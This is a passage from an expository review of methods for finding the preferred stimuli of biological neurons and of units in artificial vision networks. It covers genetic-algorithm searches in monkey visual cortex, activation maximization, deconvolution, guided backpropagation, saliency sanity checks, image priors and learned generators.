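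ALOPEX adjusts a single pattern to increase the neuron's response, while a genetic algorithm works with a population of stimuli. In the version that DiMattina and Zhang outline, stimuli survive to the next generation with a probability proportional to the firing they produce. The program then mixes the survivors' properties and changes some of them at random. Winter and colleagues ran an early test in the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, using sounds with four adjustable properties. The best sounds agreed with tuning curves that the experimenters had measured in the usual way.

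Charles Connor's group at Johns Hopkins University brought the approach to visual shape. The group had previously used fixed sets of stimuli, as in Pasupathy and Connor (2001), which tested 109 V4 cells with 366 closed shapes built from convex and concave pieces of outline. Because many shapes shared pieces, experimenters could compare a cell's responses to the same curve in different outlines. But with a fixed set, most presentations show shapes that a given cell doesn't respond to.

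Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011), in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, instead used the responses of 165 V4 neurons to choose which outlines to show them. The responses were strongly biased towards sharp curves, both bulging outwards and bending inwards. They also trained simulated V4 cells on the outlines of natural objects. Most of these cells preferred gentle curves until the simulation required sparse coding, meaning that only a few cells could be active for any one object. The tighter this requirement, the more closely the simulated cells resembled the recorded ones. Sharp curves are relatively rare in natural outlines, so a cell tuned to them is inactive most of the time.

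In 2008, Yukako Yamane, Connor and colleagues applied the strategy to three-dimensional shape in IT. They found cells tuned to arrangements of surface fragments, each with a particular orientation, curvature and position in the object. In 2012, Chia-Chun Hung, Eric Carlson and Connor reported that many IT cells also respond to an object's skeleton, the lines that run through the middle of its parts. Most of the immense number of possible solid shapes are ineffective, yet repeated runs on the same cell gave consistent results, according to DiMattina and Zhang.

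The same group later ran such a search in V4. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (2021), Srinath, Emonds and colleagues began the search for each cell with 80 random solid shapes, which looked like smooth, branching creatures. They divided the shapes into two lineages of 40 that evolved separately. The monkey saw each shape five times, each time for 750 milliseconds followed by a 250-millisecond blank, so a generation took at least 400 seconds.

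In the second generation, each lineage had 16 altered descendants of earlier shapes and 4 new random ones. Shapes that had produced more firing were more likely to have descendants. The remaining 40 stimuli were ten effective shapes from the first generation, each shown as a matte solid, a polished solid, a bright flat silhouette and a dark flat silhouette. Later generations followed the same plan, but parents could come from any earlier generation. For Srinath and colleagues' main example cell, the search ran for seven generations, or 2,800 presentations and about 47 minutes without breaks. The cell responded best to shapes with a narrow, straight shaft that ended in a bulb at the lower left.

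To find out what the successful shapes had in common, Srinath and colleagues used a method related to the spike-triggered average. They described each shape by its parts, recording properties such as position, direction, length, thickness and curvature, then weighted these descriptions by the cell's response and added them up. Parts that drive the cell appear more often as the search proceeds, so a plain sum would exaggerate their importance. If bulbs appeared in 60 shapes and points in 10, and both gave 20 spikes per second on average, the sums would be 1,200 and 200. Dividing by the number of appearances gives 20 for each.

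The final step multiplied the results from the two lineages. A feature that scores 0.9 in one lineage and 0.1 in the other gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 in both gets 0.36. This favours features that evolved in both lineages over those that did well in one by luck. The resulting averages correlated with the cells' responses at 0.78 on average. Because Srinath and colleagues had calculated these averages from the same responses, they present them only as a good description of the data. DiMattina and Zhang report a harder test for the earlier IT experiments, in which the genetic algorithm had sampled shapes widely enough for fitted models to predict responses to arbitrary shapes.

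### Noise, adaptation and local maxima

The measured response to each shape is still noisy after five presentations. The best shapes for the example cell gave about 26 spikes per second, or roughly 98 spikes over the five presentations. If the counts follow a Poisson process, the standard deviation is about 10 spikes, or 2.6 spikes per second. The experimenter cannot reliably tell a shape with a true rate of 26 from one with a true rate of 24.

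Choosing the shape with the highest measured response favours spike counts that are high by chance. Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second to all 80 shapes in a generation. The highest of the 80 measured averages will probably be about 14, and a careless experimenter might mistake that shape for the preferred stimulus. Experimenters can correct for this by measuring the top shapes again with new presentations, as Srinath and colleagues did when they showed effective shapes in four versions. Choosing parents by probability also helps, because a good shape whose count was low by chance can still have descendants.

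Adaptation causes trouble towards the end of a search, when the stimuli approach a peak and become more alike, so the cell responds less to each repetition. DiMattina and Zhang note that this happened in the three-dimensional shape experiments. The search may then move away from the best stimulus because the cell has adapted to it. Interleaving random stimuli with the evolved ones reduces the problem but uses up recording time. DiMattina and Zhang do not consider adaptation fatal, because many searches have succeeded despite it and some neurons adapt very little.

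A search can also end on a local maximum, where every small change lowers the response although a better stimulus exists elsewhere. ALOPEX is vulnerable to this because it follows a single pattern. A genetic algorithm searches more widely, and the new random shapes in each generation give it more chances to find a better stimulus. Running separate lineages helps check the result. In the example cell, a few shapes in the second lineage resembled the most effective shapes in the first. Such agreement makes an accidental result less likely, but both lineages can still miss the same better stimulus. DiMattina and Zhang also point out that nobody had compared the search methods on standard test problems, so it was hard to say which was best.

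Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face-selective cells in macaque IT change their tuning within a single response. The cells' activity is first suited to detecting a face, and soon afterwards to telling individual faces apart. A search that counts spikes over 750 milliseconds combines these stages, and repeating it would not reveal the change. A search that counted only the earliest spikes might find a different preferred stimulus for the same cell.

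### The choice of shapes

Each genetic search in V4 and IT also depended on which shape properties the experimenters had decided, before recording, to let vary. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) criticize this practice, arguing that researchers choose properties such as surface curvature by intuition, without knowing how IT organizes objects. They cite the 2008 study of three-dimensional shape as an example. If only curvature varies, the search cannot reveal tuning to other properties.

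Research on V4 shows how the choice of stimuli can hide a cell's preference. For almost 50 years, researchers had studied shape in V4 mainly with flat patterns, as Pasupathy and Connor did. When Srinath and colleagues compared solid and flat versions of the same shapes, 94 of 143 cells responded more strongly on average to the solid ones. One example cell responded about twice as strongly to solid shapes as to flat ones. No search limited to flat stimuli could have revealed this preference.

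The comparison could be called unfair, because only the solid shapes evolved and the flat ones were copies of them. Srinath and colleagues reply that most cells ranked the solid and flat versions in much the same order, so a search among either kind should have led to similar outlines. They also imaged many V4 cells at once while showing a fixed set of matched solid and flat shapes, and found essentially the same spread of preferences. This second reply is stronger because the experiment involved no evolution.

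Their shapes were also limited to smooth, branching bodies on a plain grey background, so the experiments could not have revealed a cell's preference for a patch of fur or a landscape. Image generators later widened the search by letting experimenters vary images without first listing the properties that mattered.

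## Activation maximization and deconvolution in artificial networks

Physiologists using ALOPEX and the genetic algorithms had to infer from noisy spike counts which changes to an image would make a cell fire more. In an artificial network, one backward pass computes this exactly for every pixel. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used backward passes to search for the preferred stimuli of units beyond the first layer, and called the procedure activation maximization.

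### Gradient ascent on the input

The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to a fixed length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation barely rises.

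Erhan and colleagues maximized the weighted sum that enters the unit, before its gain function. The gain function always increases, so the same image also maximizes the unit's output. They fixed the image's length at the average for each dataset. This also fixed its energy, as Berkes and Wiskott had done for quadratic units.

A network with two pixels, a and b, shows how the search can succeed or fail. It has two hidden units:

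h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b)

The unit of interest has activation 2h₁ + h₂. At (1, 0.5), h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 1.5, so the activation is 2.5. Both hidden units are on, so near this point the activation equals 2(a − b) + (a + b), or 3a − b, and the gradient is (3, −1). Adding 0.1 times the gradient moves the input to (1.3, 0.4) and raises the activation to 3.5.

Without a limit on the input's length, the activation would rise forever. If the length is limited to 1, the best input is about (0.95, −0.32), with an activation of 3.16. Rescaling the input after every step brings the search close to this optimum quickly. A search that starts at (0.89, 0.45), which has length 1, begins with an activation of 2.24 and reaches 2.60 after one step, 2.83 after two and 3.12 after six.

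Other starting points do worse. At (−0.5, 0.2), both hidden units are off, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. At (0, −1), only h₁ is on, and the gradient is (2, −2). Each step increases a and decreases b by the same amount, so a + b stays negative and h₂ never turns on. The search approaches (0.71, −0.71), where the activation is 2.83, although inputs just beyond that point give higher activations. Similarly, a search from (0, 1) never turns on h₁ and approaches an activation of only 1.41.

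### Nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues tried the procedure on two kinds of network, both trained on images without labels. In a deep belief network, each layer learns a statistical model of the activity in the layer below. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore inputs corrupted with noise. The hidden units had a smooth, S-shaped gain function instead of a rectifier, so they were never completely off.

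One dataset contained 2.5 million distorted versions of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close together. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units' responses tended to have a single peak.

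They also showed each optimized pattern to the other units, and found that it mostly activated the unit they had computed it for. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like incomplete digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, they found gratings and corners. The first-layer filters of one deep belief network looked so unlike the usual edge detectors that a researcher might have dismissed the network as a poor model of natural images. But patterns from its second layer included gratings and localized edges.

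The optimized patterns were not always possible images. When Erhan and colleagues forced the pixels of the digit patterns to stay between 0 and 1, the results were worse, so they dropped the restriction. They were looking for something like a filter, which can have negative values.

For comparison, Erhan and colleagues fixed a unit of the deep belief network in its "on" state and had the network generate images consistent with it. These samples looked like whole digits, while activation maximization produced images that looked more like parts of digits. They suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, since many other units also help shape a sample, but they had no objective measure for deciding between the methods.

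On natural image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged on a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that their smaller images had been simple enough for the method to work, but they hoped convolutional networks would allow it to work on larger ones.

### The link to electrophysiology

Nguyen and colleagues introduce activation maximization with Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats, but Erhan and colleagues, who wanted to compare what different training methods had taught their networks, said little about neuroscience. They remarked that some units resembled complex cells, and that studying single units has limitations, as studying single neurons does. They also hoped to compare their units with features that the higher visual cortex is thought to encode, but they cited no recordings of a neuron's preferred stimulus.

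Erhan and colleagues wrote that the simplest way to characterize a unit is to find the dataset examples that activate it most. But a researcher then has to decide how many examples to keep, what they have in common and which of their pixels matter. Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search to existing images, so they used optimization to look for the image that most activates the unit among all images of a given norm.

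They believed that the technique was new, and did not cite Berkes and Wiskott's earlier work on optimal stimuli. Researchers had also been inverting networks since the 1980s, which means finding an input that produces a given output. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* cites papers on this from 1986 and 1989.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) made the connection explicit in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They were inspired by the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one specific thing, and cited recordings of cells selective for faces and hands. For the optimization, they cited Berkes and Wiskott as well as Erhan and colleagues. The direct line from Hubel and Wiesel to the 2009 method is thus mostly a later interpretation, although both have the same aim.

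### A face-selective unit

Le and colleagues tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, which took 1,000 machines three days. They evaluated its units on 37,000 other images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded how accurately the best one separated faces from other images.

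The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have given 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters gave 74%. When Le and colleagues removed training images in which a standard program detected a face and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. This suggests that the unit's selectivity came largely from the faces in the videos.

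To check that the unit's preferred stimulus was a face, Le and colleagues collected the 48 test images that activated it most and used gradient ascent to compute an image of length 1. Both methods produced faces. The researchers note that the top test images may rank highly partly because of noise, and that optimization can stop at a local maximum.

The optimized image is stronger evidence than the top 48 test images. Faces made up more than a third of the test set, and Le and colleagues had picked this unit because it responded to faces, so faces were very likely to appear among the top 48. The optimization used no test images and could have produced some other pattern. The unit still misclassified about 18% of the test images, so its preferred stimulus is a poor guide to how it responds to every photograph.

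### Class scores before the softmax

Le and colleagues needed labelled test images to find their face unit. In a classifier trained with labels, each category already has its own output unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to a convolutional network of this kind, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They looked for the image I that maximizes

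S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c is the network's score for category c, ‖I‖ is the length of the image, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes the image's energy. The search treated pixel values as differences from the average training image, started with all of them at zero, and added the average back at the end. The resulting pictures often combined several aspects of a category's appearance.

The scores come from the stage before the softmax, a function that converts them into probabilities:

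P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), summed over all categories k

A search that maximizes P_c can succeed by lowering the scores of the other categories. Suppose the only two categories are cat and dog, and both have a score of 2, giving each a probability of 0.5. Raising the cat score to 4 increases the probability of "cat" to 0.88. Lowering the dog score to 0 has the same effect, without making the image any more like a cat. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, and the pictures were less clear.

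Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, and "impala" may even end up with the higher score. They therefore recommend maximizing the softmax probability, or its logarithm, to find a stimulus selective for one unit. The better choice depends on whether a researcher wants to know what raises the hartebeest score or what distinguishes a hartebeest from other animals.

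### Deconvolution

Researchers also want to know which part of an existing photograph activates a unit. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient once, at the photograph, and displayed its size at each pixel as a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a different backward pass, called deconvolution.

They first ran a photograph through the network, chose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels, repeating up to three operations at each layer:

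- **Unpooling:** on the forward pass, Zeiler and Fergus recorded where the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood came from, and on the way back they returned the signal to that position. They called the recorded positions switches.
- **Rectification:** they set negative values in the returning signal to zero.
- **Filtering:** they used the layer's own filters in reverse, spreading each value over the positions below in proportion to the weights.

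For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations from a set of photographs. In one case, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted grass in the background. They also used projections to diagnose problems in an earlier network. They shrank its first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and applied them at every second pixel instead of every fourth, which improved classification.

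Deconvolution and activation maximization can produce similar-looking pictures by different operations. Activation maximization changes an image repeatedly to raise a unit's activation. Deconvolution takes an activation that a photograph has already produced and sends it back to the pixels once. It doesn't check whether the resulting picture would activate the unit, or would do so more than the photograph did. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) accordingly puts the two in separate classes.

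Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximization needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about which changes a unit tolerates. Berkes and Wiskott's method of exploring around the best stimulus had inspired later work on the second problem, but Zeiler and Fergus thought the tolerances of higher layers were too complicated for a quadratic approximation. Their nine projections instead gave examples of the different patterns that activated a channel, though only patterns that occurred in the photographs.

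### Backward rules at a rectifier

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is almost the same as computing the gradient. The filtering and unpooling steps match, and only the treatment of rectifiers differs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two treatments in a method called guided backpropagation.

Suppose two rectifiers received inputs of 1 and −1 on the forward pass, and the signals returning to them from the layer above are −2 and 3.

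| Method | A returning value passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−2, 0) |
| Deconvolution | the returning value is positive | (0, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0) |

The gradient keeps the −2 because the first rectifier is on, and raising its input would lower the chosen unit's activation. It blocks the 3 because the second rectifier is off, so a small change in its input would have no effect. Deconvolution drops the −2 and keeps the 3, even though the second rectifier contributed nothing. Guided backpropagation removes both values, so only the gradient correctly describes how the activation would change.

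Without pooling switches, the input affects only the strength of the deconvolution projection, not its pattern. In the earlier two-pixel network, the input (1, 0.5) gives an activation of 2.5. Deconvolution multiplies this by the weights 2 and 1, sending 5 to h₁ and 2.5 to h₂, and the pixels receive (7.5, −2.5). The input (0, −1) gives an activation of 2 with h₂ off, but deconvolution still sends a signal through h₂, and the pixels receive (6, −2). Both results have the proportions 3 to −1.

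Springenberg and colleagues built a network without pooling layers, so they could run deconvolution without a photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers but failed for higher ones. They argued that a higher unit responds to many arrangements, which no single picture can represent, so the method needs a photograph to select one. Guided backpropagation makes this selection using the rectifiers that were active during the photograph's forward pass. It produced sharp pictures even for the last layers, with or without switches.

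### How much the projections depend on the unit

A picture that describes a particular unit should differ from a picture of another unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this by recording the switches and the on-off states of the rectifiers for one photograph. They held these fixed and projected back from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers, so most of their content came from the switches and rectifier states, and hence from the photograph.

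Mahendran and Vedaldi reported this for the plain gradient as well as for deconvolution and a method like guided backpropagation. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found a clear difference between these methods. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked two output categories at random, computed a map for each category and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation. This is better evidence than a visual comparison of a few pictures, but it doesn't show that the gradient maps are informative, since two patterns of unrelated noise would also be far apart.

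Nie and colleagues also explained why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures. They proved that in an untrained network with one layer of many random filters, it approximately returns the input image, whatever output the researcher selects. For example, two filters, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), both respond to the two-pixel patch (1, 0). If the signals sent back to them are both 1, the filters add up to (1.6, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. If the signals are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 1.2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gives (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the patch. With many filters, the deviations cancel out, leaving the pattern of the patch.

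In experiments by Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation recovered a recognizable cat from an untrained network with 256 filters. Deconvolution produced only noise until they added a pooling layer, whose switches supplied the missing information about the photograph. In a trained network, the recovery is partial because some patches, such as those without edges, activate few filters. The features that remain depend little on the chosen category, even though the picture looks like a selection of important ones. Nie and colleagues also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that led the network to classify it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution images hardly changed.

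Other researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports that the gradient map changed as more weights were replaced, but the guided backpropagation map did not. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared eight methods that use modified backward rules. For seven of them, including deconvolution and guided backpropagation, the maps did not depend on the weights in later layers. Those layers determine which category the network chooses, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain the choice.

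The results are mixed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tries to remove confounding factors from the randomization test and describes specially designed tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well, so how badly guided backpropagation fails may depend on the task. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to several related methods. They interpret the maps more favourably, as the input information that the network uses, though even on this view a map does not score each pixel's importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, still lists guided backpropagation as an example of a method that fails the randomization test.

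Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that activation maximization avoids this problem. It starts from noise, so no carefully selected photograph determines the switches and rectifier states, which change as the image changes. Its results can still depend on the starting point, as in the two-pixel network.

Zeiler and Fergus's grass example also retains some value, because they chose the nine photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel, and that choice depends on the channel even if the projections barely do. The choice doesn't show that the grass is responsible, but a researcher can test this by covering the grass and measuring the activation again. Zeiler and Fergus did this for a few other photographs by moving a grey square across them, and the activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that the projection had highlighted. However, the square adds a new object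 to the picture, and Grün and colleagues found that its colour affected which regions seemed important.

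## How regularizers and image generators shape the result

On handwritten digits and small patches, activation maximization needed only a limit on the image's norm. On a modern classifier, the same search usually produces fine-grained noise. A survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image computed for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but in which people see nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is any penalty, constraint or generator that steers the search towards some images and away from others. The prior makes the images readable, but it also affects what they show.

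### Why the search ends in noise

Any image is a sum of gratings, and gratings with narrower stripes have higher frequencies. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest that networks compensate for this imbalance. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest averaged 5.4. To use both kinds of filter, a unit in the next layer needs larger weights on the high-frequency ones. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it favours fine detail.

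A unit with two pixels, a and b, shows the effect. Let its activation be

(a + b) + 17(a − b)

with pixel values measured from mid-grey. In a smooth patch such as (0.9, 0.8), the sum is 1.7 and the difference is 0.1, so both terms contribute 1.7 and the activation is 3.4. A search over patches of the same length ends at (0.9, −0.8), where the activation is 0.1 + 28.9 = 29. Changing the sign of one pixel raises the activation more than eightfold and turns a smooth patch into alternating light and dark.

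Yosinski and colleagues call their explanation tentative. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point to another likely cause, a checkerboard pattern left in the gradient by pooling layers and by filters that skip positions as they move across the image.

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In one well-known case, a network labelled a barely altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Both come from following the same gradient, but an adversarial search starts from a photograph instead of a random image. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up over so many pixels. If the gradient's 154,587 entries for CaffeNet have an average size of 0.01, shifting every pixel value by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 15, provided the network is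 roughly linear over that range. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial examples also produce less of this noise, which supports the idea that the two have a common cause.

Researchers still run into this problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artefacts from unrestricted searches for images that match a concept. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts activity in the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, the model predicted about four times as much activity from the optimized image as from a photograph of a face. They see such images as adversarial, not as typical faces. The brain itself might respond quite differently.

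### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Many priors take the form of a penalty R, with a number λ that sets its strength:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Regularized activation maximization looks for the image x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is the penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. The same image maximizes exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)), and the second factor acts like a prior probability for each image. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their survey that using no penalty treats all images as equally probable. Simonyan and colleagues penalized squared length, which amounts to assuming a normal distribution centred on the average image.

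A penalty on the length of the image vector rules out extreme pixel values and pulls the picture towards grey. It does nothing about the noise by itself, because (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, −0.8) have the same length.

Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example it is |a − b|, or 0.1 for the smooth patch and 1.7 for the alternating one. With λ = 20, the smooth patch scores 3.4 − 2 = 1.4 and the alternating patch scores 29 − 34 = −5. The best patch of this length is now uniform, (0.85, 0.85), but its activation is 1.7, half that of the smooth patch, because the penalty has removed the slight edge along with the noise. A strong penalty can therefore hide part of what drives the unit and leave flat areas instead.

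Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly after every few gradient steps, so fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Like total variation, blurring suppresses real edges as well as noise and favours soft shapes. They also tried two rules for clearing the background. One resets pixels with small values to the average colour. The other resets pixels that contribute little to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. These rules can isolate the main object, but the empty background they produce is not evidence that the unit prefers empty backgrounds.

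Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognizable pictures in different styles. For the "gorilla" unit, one combination brought out coarse patterns, another fine ones, and a third a few important regions with little between them. They recommend looking at the pictures from all four together.

Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each gradient step, so that the search favours patterns that still excite the unit after small changes. If the alternating patch belongs to a longer row of light and dark pixels, sliding the row by one pixel turns (0.9, −0.8) into (−0.8, 0.9). The unit's weighted sum falls from 29 to −28.8, and the average over both positions is only 0.1. For the smooth patch, the average over both pixel orders is 1.7.

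Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes rule out patterns that work only at one exact position or angle. If a unit does respond only to such a pattern, the finished image will make it look less selective than it is.

### Fourier coordinates and fixed magnitudes

An image's Fourier coordinates are the magnitude and phase of each grating in it. The magnitude is the grating's contrast, and the phase is the position of its stripes. An image with two pixels, a and b, has only two patterns, a uniform one measured by a + b and an alternating one measured by a − b. The phase of each is a plus or minus sign.

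Olah and colleagues searched over Fourier coordinates instead of pixels and rescaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy in typical images. In the example, the rescaled coordinates are u and v, where a + b = 17u and a − b = v. The activation becomes 17u + 17v, so a gradient step changes u and v equally. When the search starts from grey, the sum therefore grows 17 times as fast as the difference, and the search moves towards patches like (0.9, 0.8). Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, because a pixel's red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together.

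Unlike a penalty, the new coordinates exclude no images. The patch (0.9, −0.8) still has an activation of 29, but the search approaches it more slowly. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different local maxima. Their searches were still improving slowly after many steps, so the picture depends partly on when the researcher stops. They stopped most of their searches after 2,560 steps.

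Fel and colleagues found that this approach fails on newer networks. They used it to compute images for all 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. On average, the computed images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs.

MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and changes only the phases. It leaves the phases free because people recognize objects mainly from phase. If the magnitudes in the example are fixed at 1.7 and 0.1, only four patches are possible: (0.9, 0.8), (0.8, 0.9) and their negatives. The best is (0.9, 0.8), with an activation of 3.4. MACO thus excludes the noise but keeps the slight edge that total variation removed.

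Requiring every picture to contain the average amount of energy at each frequency excludes images with an unusual mix of frequencies, so it would misrepresent a unit that prefers a fine mesh or a blank field. The required energy must appear somewhere in the picture even when it does not help activate the unit. Fel and colleagues deal with this filler by averaging the gradients over the whole search and making regions with small gradients transparent.

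Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 500 output units in each of three networks. Its images resembled photographs of the right category more closely than the earlier Fourier method's images did, and other classifiers recognized them more often. For images made with ResNetV2, another network, VGG16, chose the right category for 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the earlier method's images. Resemblance to photographs is a weaker test than recognition by other classifiers, because MACO copies part of the photographs' statistics. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image need not explain the network, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural mix of frequencies.

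Removing parts of MACO shows how much each one lowers activation. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO's images gave an average class score of 5.12. The score stayed about the same without the transparency mask, rose to 8.18 when random cropping was also removed, and reached 11.7 when added noise was removed too. The earlier Fourier method scored 12.4 when Fel and colleagues removed its random transformations. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to reduce activation only a little, while cropping and noise together more than halve it.

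### Learned generators

Pictures made by changing pixels often contain repeated fragments, such as pieces of bell pepper scattered around the image. Adding another fragment is an easy way to raise the activation, whereas forming one whole pepper requires coordinated changes across the image.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, left the coordination to a generator, G, which turns a latent code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had two main aims. It had to reconstruct photographs from the activity they produced in one of CaffeNet's last layers, and its output had to fool another network that tried to tell generated images from real ones. With the generator and classifier fixed, the search looks for

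y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient passes back from the unit through the classifier and then the generator to the code. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

The search can find only images that the generator can produce, which excludes most of the noise. But the generator also adds textures, lighting and backgrounds that it learned from photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the search by choosing the settings that produced the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable the image was, so a clear picture is not evidence of a strong response.

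The generator had learned from CaffeNet's activity, and it made better pictures for CaffeNet than for GoogLeNet, another classifier trained on the same photographs, or for a 50-layer residual network. Nguyen and colleagues note that the greater depth of these two networks may also have weakened the gradient. Differences between two networks' pictures may therefore reflect how well the method works on each network, not what the units prefer.

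### Several pictures of one unit

A unit can respond to quite different images. CaffeNet's "grocery store" unit, for example, has to respond to rows of fruit and to a shop seen from the car park. A single search may mix such subjects or show only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, start the search from several different images:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category through the network and record the activity of 4,096 units in a late layer.
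2. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map so that those with similar activity lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each of the ten averages.

For "bell pepper", this produced a single red pepper on white, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", it produced different kinds of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. The network scored two of the grocery images higher for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store", as it might with photographs of fruit displays.

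The method returns ten pictures even if the unit responds the same way to all ten kinds of photograph. Each search also starts from an average of real photographs, so some of the variety comes from the training set. A researcher can check this by comparing the activation from each finished picture with the activation from its starting image.

Olah and colleagues optimized several images together, with a penalty for similarity. They measured similarity by comparing which channels tended to be active together at the same places within each image. For one unit, an ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly responded to fur. Dataset examples, including a photograph of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, broadly supported this.

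The penalty can also create differences that don't reflect the unit's preferences. The earlier unit with response 3a + 4b has a single best stimulus at fixed energy. Pushing two images 20 degrees to either side of it lowers the response from 5 to 4.7, so neither is an alternative optimum. For a complex cell with response a² + b², images can move apart around the circle of best stimuli without lowering the response. Comparing activations therefore helps distinguish real variety from differences forced by the penalty. Olah and colleagues also report that the penalty sometimes makes unrelated details appear, such as eyes.

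### Sparse-autoencoder features and EnergyDPS

Sometimes the varied images that activate a unit have no obvious theme. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Instead of single units, many researchers now study features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are strongly active for any one image. Each feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units, and a search can maximize its activation in the same way as a unit's.

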